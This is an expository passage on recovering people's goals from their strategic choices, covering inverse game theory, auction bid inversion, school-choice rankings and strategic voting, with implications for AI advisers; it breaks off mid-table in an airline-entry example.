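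### Predicting play without settling on a goal

In an earlier paper, *Computational Rationalization* (2011), Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell predict behaviour without choosing a single goal. They assume that each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights. A player's regret is how much they would have gained by replacing one action with another. The researchers look for predictions that would give the players no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights are. Many predictions usually pass this test, so they choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the test allows. This prediction has the smallest worst-case error of those that pass.

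They tested the method on an invented rush hour in which seven drivers each chose one of four routes, giving 16,384 possible outcomes. After 16 observations, it predicted almost as well as it ever would. Counting how often each outcome occurred took about 10,000 observations to predict better than the method did.

Waugh and colleagues also changed the game by adding a highway, adding a driver, making fuel matter more, or putting roadworks on the main road. On their measure of error, the method scored between 3.0 and 3.5 in the new games, compared with 3.3 to 4.2 for a standard statistical model. Treating every outcome as equally likely would have scored about 6.8, and knowing the true behaviour about 2.7. The drivers were simulated, and the method was given the features they cared about. Still, the result is good evidence that a model built on utilities can carry over to a changed game better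 than a record of habits can.

### Why many goals fit the same play

Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes never gains by deviating, so a utility of zero for everything fits any record of play. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude this solution by requiring the utilities to add up to 1, but that still allows indifference. In the arms example, each of the four outcomes could have a utility of 1/4. They suggest avoiding constant utilities by choosing non-negative numbers with the highest entropy, but here that would select the constant utilities, because entropy is highest when all the numbers are equal. Elsewhere in the paper they use a better rule, which requires that the person's own action changes their utility in at least one situation.

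Excluding indifference still leaves many candidate goals, because an equilibrium shows only how the observed outcome compares with those a player could have reached by changing only their own action. If two countries always arm, we can infer only that the first country values both being armed at least as much as being the only one to disarm. We learn nothing about how it values the two outcomes in which its rival disarms.

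More data of the same type wouldn't fill this gap. Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, imagine an observer with far more data than anyone has in practice, who sees how players take turns in the full game and in every smaller game made by removing some of the possible endings. When only two endings remain, the player who moves where the paths to them split reveals which one they prefer. But Ray and Zhou conclude that a player's preference between two outcomes "can never be recovered" if the player can't change one into the other by changing only their own action. Examples include Darcy's preference for Elizabeth accepting his proposal rather than refusing it, and a country's preference between mutual armament and mutual disarmament, since moving from one to the other takes both countries.

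An adviser could try to fill the gap with neutral assumptions, but different neutral assumptions give different answers from the same record. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes without ties. Twelve of them fit a country that arms against an armed rival, and four of those twelve favour the treaty. An adviser that treated the rankings as equally likely would put the chance of a "yes" vote at one third. The method of Waugh and colleagues, applied to the same record with a separate unknown utility for each outcome, gives one half. A country that cares only about seeing its rival disarmed would regret nothing in the record, and neither would one that cares only about seeing its rival armed, so the method favours neither vote.

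### What play can't reveal about other people's actions

The arms example also has a gap that remains even if the rival sometimes disarms. Take any utility function u(a, s) and add an amount c(s) that depends only on what the others do. If the person expects the others to do s with probability p(s), the average utility of each action a becomes

Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s) + Σₛ p(s) × c(s).

The second sum is the same for every action, so the change doesn't affect which action is best. Mistakes don't reveal the change either, because the quantal response formula uses only differences in average utility, where the added amount cancels out. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for both perfect and noisy responses.

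The advantage seeker and the lover of arms differ in this way. Their utilities are the same when the rival arms, and the advantage seeker's are 3 higher when the rival disarms. They respond identically to every belief about the rival and make the same mistakes equally often, so no record of this game can distinguish them. The same is true of the security seeker and the matcher, who just wants to do whatever the rival does. The security seeker's utility is 2 higher than the matcher's when the rival disarms and the same when the rival arms.

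We can see what is missing by splitting the value of the treaty into two parts:

u(disarm/disarm) − u(arm/arm) = [u(disarm/disarm) − u(disarm/arm)] − [u(arm/arm) − u(disarm/arm)].

The first bracket is what the person gains when the rival disarms, if the person has no weapons. The second is what the person gains by arming against an armed rival.

| Person | Gain from arming against an armed rival | Gain from arming against a disarmed rival | Gain from the rival disarming, for an unarmed person | Gain from the treaty |
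|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Matcher | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage seeker | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Lover of arms | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Play can reveal the two gains from arming, but it contains no information about the last two columns.

This is a serious problem for an AI that negotiates. Negotiators ask other people to change what they do and offer something in return, so they need to know what those changes are worth to the person they represent. An AI that had learned only from play could predict every decision to arm and still be unable to determine whether to sign the treaty. People might trust it to negotiate anyway because its predictions were accurate.

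The proof depends on the person's action having no effect on the rival's. If the rival instead waits to see what the person does and then matches it, arming leads to arm/arm and disarming leads to disarm/disarm. The advantage seeker then disarms, because disarm/disarm gives 3 and arm/arm gives only 1, while the lover of arms still arms. An adviser looking for evidence about a treaty should therefore search the record for times when one side moved first and expected the other to match its move. If there are none, the adviser would learn more from a single honest answer to the question about the treaty than from any number of further observations of the original game.

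### What mistakes reveal

Play can still reveal the two gains from arming, and it reveals them more easily when people make mistakes. Let g₁ be the gain from arming against an armed rival, g₂ the gain from arming against a disarmed one, and q the chance that the rival arms. The odds of arming are the probability of arming divided by the probability of disarming. Under the quantal response formula,

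log(odds of arming) = β × [q × g₁ + (1 − q) × g₂].

The log-odds are β times a weighted average of the two gains. One value of q gives one equation with two unknowns, so we need to see the person respond to at least two values of q.

Suppose β is 1 and a country arms about 65% of the time when its rival arms with probability 0.8. The log-odds are 0.6, so 0.8g₁ + 0.2g₂ = 0.6. This equation fits the security seeker, with gains of 1 and −1, but also a mild lover of arms who gains 0.6 from arming whatever the rival does. Now suppose the rival's chance of arming falls to 0.3. A mild lover of arms would still arm about 65% of the time, but this country arms about 40% of the time. Its log-odds are −0.4, so 0.3g₁ + 0.7g₂ = −0.4. The only solution to both equations is g₁ = 1 and g₂ = −1, which are the security seeker's gains.

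A perfectly rational country would reveal less in these two situations. It would always arm in the first and always disarm in the second, so we would learn the signs of the two averages but not their sizes.

Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. If the leader has m actions, it can learn the follower's utilities by trying m linearly independent strategies, however many actions the follower has. Linear independence means that each strategy adds an equation that the others don't already imply. The leader learns everything except the part of the follower's utility that depends only on the leader's action, which no response can reveal.

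That result assumes the leader can see the follower's exact probabilities. If it sees only individual choices, the number it must observe grows in proportion to m × log(mn/δ)/(ρε²), where n is the number of follower actions, ε the allowed error, δ the allowed chance of failure and ρ the smallest probability with which the follower takes any action. With perfectly rational followers, earlier methods could need exponentially more observations as the game grew. But a nearly perfectly rational follower is still hard to learn from, because it takes some actions so rarely that ρ is very small. At β = 10, for example, a security seeker would fail to arm against an armed rival only about one time in 22,000.

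These results depend on strong conditions. The leader must know β, and the follower's mistakes must follow the formula. Wu and colleagues cite experiments that put the equivalent of β anywhere from 4 to 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1. They tested their method only on computer-generated games because they couldn't access the confidential data on human behaviour. Some of the tests used ten million observations. The leader also chooses which strategies to try, but an adviser to one country usually can't make the rival arm more or less often and has to wait for the rival to change by itself.

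### Assuming that the players are enemies

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates payoffs from equilibrium play without choosing either player's strategy. It studies zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. It assumes that both players respond noisily, that the analyst knows how noisily, and that the payoffs depend on a limited number of unknown weights. If the players have m and n actions, their choice frequencies provide m + n − 2 linear equations. Liao and colleagues prove that the data determine the weights if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights. When each player has two actions, there are only two equations for the four entries in the payoff table, so the analyst has to assume a simpler form for the payoffs.

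When the condition fails, the method returns a set of payoffs instead of a single answer. Liao and colleagues prove that this set approaches the true feasible set as the data grow, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations. Showing the remaining uncertainty in this way is often more useful to an adviser than a precise guess.

The zero-sum assumption also removes much of the uncertainty about how much a player values other people's actions. If we add something to the first player's payoff whenever the second player disarms, we have to subtract it from the second player's payoff. The second player would then disarm less often, which we could see in the record of play. The method can therefore infer what one player wants the rival to do from what the rival avoids doing.

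Assuming a zero-sum game is reasonable in chess or poker, but it's a poor basis for negotiation. No treaty can make both sides of a zero-sum game better off, so an adviser that made this assumption about two security seekers would have ruled out their best outcome before looking at any data.

An adviser can sometimes check the assumption. In a zero-sum game, equilibria are interchangeable, so if each player takes their part from a different equilibrium, the result is also an equilibrium. Lee (2009) found in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games* that interchangeability is the only condition that separates zero-sum play from equilibrium play in general. Two security seekers violate it, because it is an equilibrium for both to arm or for both to disarm, but not for one to arm while the other disarms. If the countries have only ever been armed, though, nothing in the record could violate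 the condition.

### When nobody knows how rational the players are

Most of these calculations assume that β is known. If it isn't, an observer can recover only the product of β and the utilities from play. For example, a country that arms 73% of the time against an armed rival could gain 1 from arming and have β = 1. It could also care ten times as much, gaining 10 from arming, but be much worse at choosing, with β = 0.1.

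*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) estimates players' reward weights and their rationality, expressed as a noise level, together in zero-sum games. The method first estimates the ratio of the weights to the noise level, then assumes an overall size for the weights, which determines the noise level. In a test with 10,000 observations and a true noise level of 2, the average error in the weights was 0.12. A method that needs the noise level as an input had an error of 0.14 when given the correct value, 0.50 when given 1, and 1.04 when given 4.

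The comparison slightly favors the joint method, which started with the correct size of the weights. Virk and colleagues show that if the assumed size is wrong, the estimated noise level is wrong by the same factor, but the estimated relative importance of the weights is still correct. Relative importance is enough to find one person's best action, but averaging over several possible goals also requires the scale of each one.

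A more basic problem is that β could be negative. The quantal response formula uses only the product β × U, so flipping both signs changes none of the probabilities. A country that usually arms might want weapons and usually choose well, or it might want not to have them and usually choose badly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that this problem affects all attempts to learn goals from behaviour alone. The same behaviour could come from a perfectly rational person whose goal is to behave that way, a person with the opposite goal who always makes the worst choice for achieving it, or a person with no goal who follows a rule. They also showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because these alternatives can be as simple as the true explanation.

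We rely on what we already know about governments and people when we reject the idea that a government always does the opposite of what it wants. The record of play doesn't contain that knowledge, and an AI needs some of it before it can learn any goal from choices. The AI also needs assumptions about which mistakes people are likely to make, because a government that arms against a disarmed rival might be seeking an advantage, or it might be seeking security and not have noticed that the rival disarmed.

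### Choosing one goal from many

When many utility functions fit the data, an adviser may still need to pick one. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inverse Game Theory*, propose picking the incenter. This is the candidate furthest from the edges of the feasible set, measured by angle. Each observation helps define an edge, so a candidate far from all the edges will still fit if the data contain small errors. The method works for games with many players and continuous choices, such as setting prices. It can also handle play that isn't quite an equilibrium, by seeking utilities that violate the inequalities as little as possible.

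Cui and colleagues tested the method on simulated markets with known utilities. When two firms competed on price, the average error in the estimated utilities was about 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the best of the other methods. When three firms competed on quantity, the errors were 0.56 and 1.09. These figures are for a version of the method that also used some information about the shape of the firms' utility functions.

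The incenter is a sensible choice for noisy data, but it builds in an assumption about what people want from others. Suppose we apply it to a country that arms against both armed and disarmed rivals. The feasible set has two edges, where arming stops being better against an armed rival and against a disarmed rival, respectively. The candidate furthest from both edges assigns 1 to arming and −1 to disarming, whatever the rival does. Apart from scale, these are the utilities of the lover of arms. If the country was really an advantage seeker, the adviser using them would turn down a treaty worth 2 to the country.

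The rule makes the equivalent mistake with a country that arms only against an armed rival. The incenter assigns a utility of 1 to doing the same as the rival and −1 to doing something different, which describes a country that only wants to match its rival. An adviser using these utilities would find no gain from the treaty, although a real security seeker would gain 2. In both cases the data don't show whether the country cares what its rival does, and the rule chooses utilities that average zero for each of the rival's actions. An adviser could avoid the mistake by keeping the whole feasible set and checking whether every candidate in it implies the same vote.

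### Does any goal fit?

Even if a record can't identify a goal, it may show that the players weren't in equilibrium. Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, asks when some set of preferences would make the choices we observe in many related games the Nash equilibria of those games. As Ray and Zhou explain, Sprumont assumes we see the choices in every smaller game formed by removing some of the players' actions, and finds conditions on how those choices may change as actions are added or removed.

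Nobody has records that complete, but *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability* (Galambos, 2011) shows that testing is still fairly easy with less data, as long as the record also includes what each player would choose when everyone else's action is fixed. For two countries, this means seeing how each responds to an armed rival and to a disarmed one. The test then works much like an ordinary check that one person's choices are consistent.

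Without those observations, the general problem is NP-complete, even with two players. The difficulty comes from outcomes that the players didn't choose. Suppose we have seen all the equilibria of the arms game and mutual disarmament isn't one of them. At least one country must then want to arm when the other is disarmed, but we don't know which. Each such outcome adds the same uncertainty, and the combinations multiply. Galambos gives an example with only four small games in which the choices pass the simple test, although no preferences could explain them.

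If we don't know what game people are playing, there may be nothing to test. Nishimura (2014) describes a result by Bossert and Sprumont for an observer who sees only the outcomes, not the structure of the game, the number of players or their preferences. Any pattern of choices then fits some game in which the players reason back from the last move. An adviser that is free to invent hidden players and moves can explain any choices, so it should establish what the game is before inferring goals.

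Passing a test doesn't show that the players are stuck in a bad equilibrium, either. Sprumont proves that when two players make one definite choice in each game, any behaviour that fits Nash equilibrium also fits preferences under which every outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Two armed countries might want only security and both prefer to disarm, or they might want arms for their own sake, already have what they want, and regard an offer to negotiate disarmament as a threat.

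## Can a goal be recovered from real bids, school rankings and votes?

Researchers tested most of the methods above on simulated players. Economists have also estimated goals from the choices of real bidders, parents and voters, and in a few experiments they knew the true goals and could check their estimates. They make the problem easier by assuming more about what people want. In an auction, for example, they usually assume that a bidder cares only about getting the item and what it costs, so the only unknown is how much the item is worth to each bidder.

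### Working back from a bid to a value

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Someone who values a painting at £1,000 will bid less than that, because winning at £1,000 would gain them nothing. How much less depends on the competition, so the bid reflects both the value they place on the painting, which is evidence of their goal, and their reaction to the other bidders.

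Let v be the bidder's value, b their bid and n the number of bidders. Let G(b) be the probability that a particular rival bids less than b, and let g(b) be the density of rival bids at b, which measures how many rival bids fall close to it. If rivals bid independently, the bidder beats all of them with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected gain is

(v − b) × G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

A slightly higher bid is more likely to win but costs more if it would have won anyway. At the best bid these two effects balance:

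(v − b) × (n − 1) × g(b) × G(b)ⁿ⁻² = G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

Rearranging gives

v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1) × g(b)).

An analyst with enough past bids can estimate everything on the right-hand side. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed that the bids and the number of bidders identify the distribution of values, without any assumption about its shape. The result requires bidders' values to be private and independent of one another.

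Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With two bidders, each bids half their value in equilibrium. Bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so G(b)/g(b) equals b and the formula gives v = b + b = 2b. With five bidders, each bids four-fifths of their value. G(b)/g(b) still equals b, but the formula divides it by n − 1 = 4, which gives v = b + b/4.

Someone with a value of 0.5 therefore bids 0.4 against four rivals. An analyst who thinks there were only two bidders would double the bid and estimate the value at 0.8. Taking the bid itself as the value would give 0.4, which is much closer to the truth. So an AI that infers goals using wrong assumptions about the competition can do worse than one that takes bids at face value.

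The formula can recover a goal, which wasn't possible in the arms game, because it assumes that losing is worth the same to a bidder whoever wins. Suppose a bidder values an item at 0.3 and would lose 0.2 if a competitor got it. With two bidders, the expected gain is (0.3 − b) × G(b) − 0.2 × (1 − G(b)), which equals (0.5 − b) × G(b) − 0.2. The last term doesn't depend on the bid, so this person bids exactly like someone who values the item at 0.5 and doesn't care who else gets it. If the competitor lost interest and the seller offered the item for 0.4, an AI using the estimated value of 0.5 would buy it, and the person would lose 0.1.

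### Checking the estimates against known values

In a laboratory, experimenters can assign each bidder a value and test whether a method recovers it. Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, ran this test on bids from an earlier experiment with 18 business students. In each auction, each student received a random value between $0 and $30, and the winner earned their value minus their bid. Students submitted one bid in case there were three bidders and another in case there were six.

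The students bid more than the equilibrium predicts. With three bidders, they bid about 81% of their value instead of about 67%. With six, they bid about 87% instead of about 83%. If bids are spread evenly from zero, the formula multiplies each bid by 1.5 when there are three bidders and by 1.2 when there are six, so the estimated values are roughly 22% and 4% too high, respectively.

The actual estimates followed this pattern. With three bidders, the formula assigned many students values between $30 and $40, although nobody had a value above $30. With six bidders, Bajari and Hortacsu could not statistically distinguish the estimated distribution of values from the true one. Strong competition brings bids closer to values, so the same kind of mistake distorts the estimates less.

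Bajari and Hortacsu found by accident that the three-bidder estimates improved greatly when they let each student have a different distribution of values. This was odd, because the experimenters had drawn everyone's values from the same distribution. One possible explanation is that some students enjoyed winning. The most aggressive bidder's estimated values were about 1.23 times the assigned ones. If this student enjoyed winning, the higher figure may describe their goal better than the assigned one. But if they misunderstood the auction, an AI that used the higher figure would repeat an expensive mistake.

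The model based on quantal response did worst, which matters because many methods for learning goals assume that people's mistakes follow its formula. Someone with a value of $1 has almost no chance of winning against five rivals, so nearly every bid below $10 has about the same expected payoff. The formula predicts that they will choose among those bids almost at random. Students with low values instead bid close to their values, and nobody bid above their value. To use the model, Bajari and Hortacsu had to assume that students' values were the same in the three-bidder and six-bidder auctions, because bids from a single kind of auction couldn't identify both the values and the amount of noise.

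Bajari and Hortacsu also allowed for dislike of risk, a common explanation for overbidding. The same students seemed to dislike risk much more with three bidders than with six, and the standard method gave implausible estimates in two of the three sessions. When they fixed the dislike of risk at a figure from earlier experiments, the estimated values were about as good as those from the model that let bidders differ. An analyst of real auctions might not have such a figure.

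### Assuming less about bidders

Some methods make weaker assumptions but give less precise answers. In *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions* (2003), Philip Haile and Elie Tamer studied auctions in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. They assumed only that people don't bid more than an item is worth to them, and don't let a rival win at a price they were willing to beat.

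Suppose a lamp sells for £100, each new bid must be at least £5 higher than the last, and one bidder's highest bid was £60. The lamp is worth at least £60 to this bidder, because they bid that much, and no more than £105, because otherwise they would have bid again. These bounds hold even if the bidder has no idea what the others are doing. But an adviser could not use them to decide whether the bidder should pay £80 for a similar lamp.

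Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, note that such bounds are often very wide, and suggest another assumption for people who take part in the same auction many times, such as advertisers who bid for clicks on a search engine while the competition keeps changing. Instead of assuming that every bid is a best response, they assume that advertisers learn well enough to have little regret. Regret is how much more an advertiser would have earned on average by using the best single bid throughout.

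Suppose an advertiser's bids in one week got 100 clicks for $100. A higher fixed bid would have got 150 clicks for $200, and a lower one would have got 60 clicks for $40. If the advertiser has no regret, the 50 extra clicks were worth no more than the extra $100, so a click is worth at most $2. The last 40 clicks were worth at least the $60 they cost, so a click is worth at least $1.50. Allowing for a regret of $10 over the week widens the range to between $1.25 and $2.20. This calculation doesn't assume that the advertiser predicted anyone's bid or reached an equilibrium.

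Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to Microsoft's search advertising auctions and found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated values. But nobody except the advertisers knew the true values.

Nisan and Noti (2017) tested the regret method in a laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*. They put 120 people into groups of five, either told them what each click was worth to them or let them discover it, and ran an auction every second for 25 minutes. People kept changing their bids and never settled into an equilibrium. When the auction used a payment rule like those common on search engines, the regret method's typical error was about 26% of the true value, compared with 29% and 31% for two methods that assume equilibrium or best responses. Under a rule that makes honest bidding the best strategy, the regret method and an average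 of each person's bids were both off by 23%.

The errors were much larger for people with low values. In the auctions where bidding honestly was the best strategy, the typical error was around 40% for those with the lowest value and 13% for those with the highest. People with the lowest value were supposed to end up with the worst advertising slots, but they kept trying to win better ones. They earned less than half of what their best fixed bid would have earned, while people with the highest value lost less than 6%. Nisan and Noti had assigned the values at random, so the gap wasn't due to a difference in ability. An AI that learned from these bids would overestimate how much the people who cared least about clicks wanted them, and might keep overspending on those people's behalf.

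Nisan and Noti got better estimates when they averaged all the possible values, giving more weight to those that implied less regret, instead of using only the value with the lowest regret.

Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, modeled how advertisers change their bids and tested the model on two weeks of data from thousands of Bing advertisers. It predicted bids about as well as standard machine learning in stable conditions, and significantly better when the market changed. Models in which advertisers learn also predicted bids better than models in which they always best respond. Predictions improved again when Noti and Syrgkanis assumed that advertisers wanted their ads to be seen as well as clicked. In the earlier model, advertisers cared only about clicks and money, so its estimate of a click's value may have included some of the value of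 being seen.

### School rankings as choices among lotteries

The parent who lists a second-choice school first has the same kind of problem as a bidder. Many school systems use immediate acceptance, in which each school first gives its places to children who listed it first. Those places are final, and children who listed the school second are considered only for what is left. If a child doesn't get into a popular first choice, the second choice may already be full.

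In *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, Agarwal and Somaini (2018) treat each possible ranking as a lottery ticket that gives the child some chance of a place at each school. Parents submit the ranking whose chances they like best, which may not list the schools in their true order of preference.

Suppose there are three schools, A, B and C, and C always has room. A child whose parents list A first has a 30% chance of getting into A and otherwise goes to C, because B fills up in the first round. A child whose parents list B first has an 80% chance of getting into B and otherwise goes to C. If we set the value of C at 0, listing A first is worth 0.3 times the value of A, and listing B first is worth 0.8 times the value of B.

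| Family | Value of A | Value of B | Listing A first | Listing B first | School listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A but also likes B | 10 | 7 | 3.0 | 5.6 | B |
| Strongly prefers A | 10 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | A |
| Prefers B | 4 | 9 | 1.2 | 7.2 | B |

A family that lists B first reveals only that it values B at least three-eighths as much as A, so it could prefer either school. Listing A first reveals more, because the risk is justified only if the family values A at least eight-thirds as much as B. The ranking therefore gives some information about how strongly the family prefers A, which a simple list of favourites would not.

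We can tell the first family from the third only if the odds change. Suppose A adds a classroom, and the chance of getting in rises to 60%. Listing A first is now worth 6 to the first family, so it switches to A. It is worth only 2.4 to the third family, which still lists B. Most families apply only once, but an analyst can compare similar groups of families in different years. Agarwal and Somaini also use distance, since families should like a school more if they live nearer to it. This assumes that families don't choose where to live because they like a particular school.

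They applied the method to five years of kindergarten applications in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where parents could list up to three programmes. First they estimated the chances of admission with each list by repeatedly sampling other families' lists and rerunning the assignment. Then they looked for the distribution of preferences that made the families' actual lists most likely, measuring the value of a school by how far a family would travel to it.

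There was good evidence that parents were reacting to the odds of admission. Children had priority at the two schools nearest their home. At the boundary where this priority ended, the chance that a family listed a school first fell by almost 6 percentage points, and by about 7 points at popular schools. A family's liking for a school should change gradually with distance, so the sudden fall suggests that families were choosing strategically.

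Agarwal and Somaini estimate that 83% of children got the school their parents listed first, but only 72% got their true first choice. The gap was wider for children who paid for school lunches (79% and 65%), because they faced more competition for their places at popular schools. The Graham & Parks school was the true favourite of about 25% of families, but only about 16% would list it first. A city that used the lists to decide which schools to expand or copy would underestimate demand for its most popular school.

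Treating the rankings as honest can also reverse a policy decision. Agarwal and Somaini compared Cambridge's system with deferred acceptance, in which schools assign places provisionally until they have considered every application, so parents lose nothing by listing a popular school first. Deferred acceptance was better by the equivalent of 0.07 miles of travel for the average child when they treated the rankings as honest, but Cambridge's system was better by 0.08 miles when they treated the rankings as strategic.

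The two readings differ on how much families like their lower choices. Deferred acceptance gives more children their fourth or fifth choice instead of leaving them without a place. If the rankings are read as honest, about half of families prefer at least five schools to being unassigned, so this is a benefit. If they are read as strategic, about half prefer no more than two schools to being unassigned, and parents put long shots second and third because they don't much mind missing out on the other schools. The difference between the systems is small on either reading, but a city would choose a different system depending on which reading it used.

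### Families who misjudge the odds or ignore them

The strategic reading assumes that parents know their chances of admission, but many may not. Agarwal and Somaini tried a model in which parents use last year's odds, and another in which they know how popular each school is but not how priorities affect their own child. In both models, the advantage of Cambridge's system shrank to about 0.03 miles, and in the first the true advantage could easily be zero. The estimates of which schools families liked changed less, partly because the same schools were popular every year.

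In a further model, some parents list schools in their true order even when it hurts their chances. Agarwal and Somaini estimate that about a third of families do this. Their children got their true first choice slightly more often than the children of strategic parents (78% compared with 76%), because their parents didn't give up on popular schools. But they got their second choice only about half as often, and more of them ended up with no place. The average honest family still did slightly better under Cambridge's system than it would have under deferred acceptance.

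The estimate of one-third depends heavily on the model, because almost any list is the best choice for a family with some set of preferences. When Agarwal and Somaini assumed that every parent was strategic and knew the odds, they could explain 97% of the lists. So a list that puts a popular school first could come from an honest family or from a strategic one that loves the school. To separate the two kinds of family, Agarwal and Somaini assumed that both have the same range of preferences and that everyone is either completely honest or completely strategic. They mention a similar study in Barcelona that classified over 94% of households as strategic.

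It is also much easier to learn what families in general want than what one family wants. In the three-school example, the method can use the number of families that switch when the odds change to estimate how many prefer A. It can't tell which of the families that listed B would have switched. A city can use the estimate to plan new classrooms, but an assistant filling in one child's form would have to ask the parents.

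An analyst can rely less on the rankings by looking at where children end up. Fack, Grenet and He (2015), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, studied 1,590 students applying to 11 high schools in Paris, which uses a version of deferred acceptance and ranks applicants mainly by grades. Each school has a cutoff, the lowest score it accepted that year. Fack and colleagues assume students get their favourite school among those whose cutoffs they met. If a student with a score of 70 goes to a school with a cutoff of 60, we can infer that they prefer it to another school with a cutoff of 65. We can't tell how much they like a school with a cutoff of 80, even if they left it off their list.

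The Paris data were consistent with this assumption but not with the assumption that students listed schools honestly. Students may leave out a popular school if they expect it to reject them, even when listing it would do no harm. Treating the lists as honest led to serious underestimates of how much students liked popular or small schools, much as in Cambridge. Fack and colleagues also offer a more cautious method, which assumes only that students rank the schools they list in their true order of preference. It gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.

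### Votes

Voters react to one another too. Suppose someone values a win for the left-wing candidate at 10, the centrist at 7 and the right-wing candidate at 0. In their district, one vote has an 8 in a million chance of deciding between the centrist and the right, a 1 in a million chance of deciding between the left and the centrist, and a 1 in a million chance of deciding between the left and the right. A vote for the centrist is worth 8 × 7 − 1 × 3 = 53 millionths, because it might keep out the right but might also defeat the left. A vote for the left is worth 1 × 10 + 1 × 3 = 13 millionths, so this person votes for the centrist. If the left and the centrist swapped places in the polls, a vote for the left would be worth 83 millionths and a vote for the centrist 4, and the same person would vote for the left.

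Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe estimated how common strategic voting is in *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2013), using data from a Japanese general election. They distinguish strategic voters, who consider how their vote could affect the result, from misaligned voters, who vote for someone other than their favourite. A strategic voter whose favourite is a front-runner will usually still vote for that candidate. To detect strategic voting, Kawai and Watanabe used the fact that similar towns can be in districts with very different contests. If everyone voted for their favourite, these towns should vote alike after accounting for differences between the candidates.

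One study estimated that between 63% and 85% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of those voted for someone other than their favourite. The estimates are ranges because the same preferences can produce different election results, depending on which candidates voters believe have a chance.

An AI that assumed everyone had voted for their favourite would therefore usually be right, but its mistakes would mostly be about supporters of candidates with little chance. If 9% of voters prefer a small party and a third of them vote for someone else, the party gets 6%. The AI then underestimates the party's support by a third, even though it is wrong about only 3% of voters. Voting for a favourite also doesn't show that a voter ignores the odds, since many of these voters would vote differently if their favourite fell far behind.

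### The same choice with different beliefs

A vote for the centrist could come from someone who likes the centrist best, or from a supporter of the left who thinks the left can't win. The economist Charles Manski made the same point about the ultimatum game in *Identification of Decision Rules in Experiments on Simple Games of Proposal and Response* (2002). A proposer who offers an equal split may care about fairness, or may want as much money as possible and expect the other player to refuse anything less.

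Suppose a proposer has £10 and can offer either an equal split or £2, and is sure that the other player would accept an equal split. Let q be the proposer's estimate of the probability that the other player would accept £2. With Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, offering £2 is worth q × (8 − 6λ), where λ is the proposer's dislike of being ahead, and offering an equal split is worth 5. A proposer with q = 0.9 offers the equal split only if λ is above about 0.41, but one with q = 0.6 offers it even if λ is 0, because 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, which is less than 5.

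Even if we assume that proposers know how often people refuse, an equal offer doesn't show that they care about fairness. In the experiment by Falk and colleagues, 44% of responders refused 80/20 splits when the proposer could have split the money equally. With £10 to divide, a selfish proposer who knew this would expect 0.56 × £8 = £4.48 from offering £2, so they would choose the equal split. The motive matters because an AI bargaining on the proposer's behalf with someone who would accept anything should offer £2 if the proposer is selfish and £5 if their λ is 0.6.

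The auction formula can produce the same error when the bidder, rather than the analyst, has the facts wrong. Suppose there are two bidders, but one with a value of 0.5 thinks there are five and so bids 0.4. An analyst who knows the true number and assumes that the bidder does too will estimate the bidder's value as 0.8.

One remedy is to ask people what they expect. Charles Bellemare, Sabine Kröger and Arthur van Soest did this with a large representative sample of the Dutch population in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population Using Experimental Decisions and Subjective Probabilities* (2008). They asked proposers in an ultimatum game how likely other people were to accept various offers, and used the answers to estimate how much the proposers disliked inequality. The resulting model predicted people's choices, including choices not used to fit it, much better than a model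 that assumed their expectations were correct.

Researchers can do the same for schools. Agarwal and Somaini (2019) say in their review, *Revealed Preference Analysis of School Choice Models*, that analysts may need to collect more information when they doubt that families know their chances of admission. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman, for example, surveyed families in New Haven about their beliefs and used the answers to estimate preferences. An AI assistant could ask a parent, "How likely do you think your child is to get into each school?" The answer would help it understand the ranking and might reveal a mistake it could correct before the parent submits the form. But people's stated probabilities can be rough, and someone who has never thought about the odds may make up a number.

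### When several equilibria fit

Even if everyone's beliefs are correct, the same goals can lead to more than one equilibrium. This is less of a problem when analysts can see the odds each person faced. Agarwal and Somaini estimate the chances of admission from the lists families submitted, so they don't need to know why families settled on one equilibrium instead of another. The auction formula likewise uses the bids rivals made.

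The problem is harder when an analyst sees one decision by each player in each of many separate markets. Suppose two airlines each decide whether to fly a route, and a rival's presence always reduces profits. On some routes, either airline could make money alone, but both would lose money if they competed. These routes have two equilibria, each with only one airline flying, and the airlines' profits don't determine which one occurs.

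Suppose we look at 100 routes.

| Who flies | Number of routes | Could airline 1 make money there alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Both airlines | 20 | Yes |
| Only airline 1 | 40 | Yes |
| Only airline 2 | 30 | Unknown |
| Neither | 10 | No |

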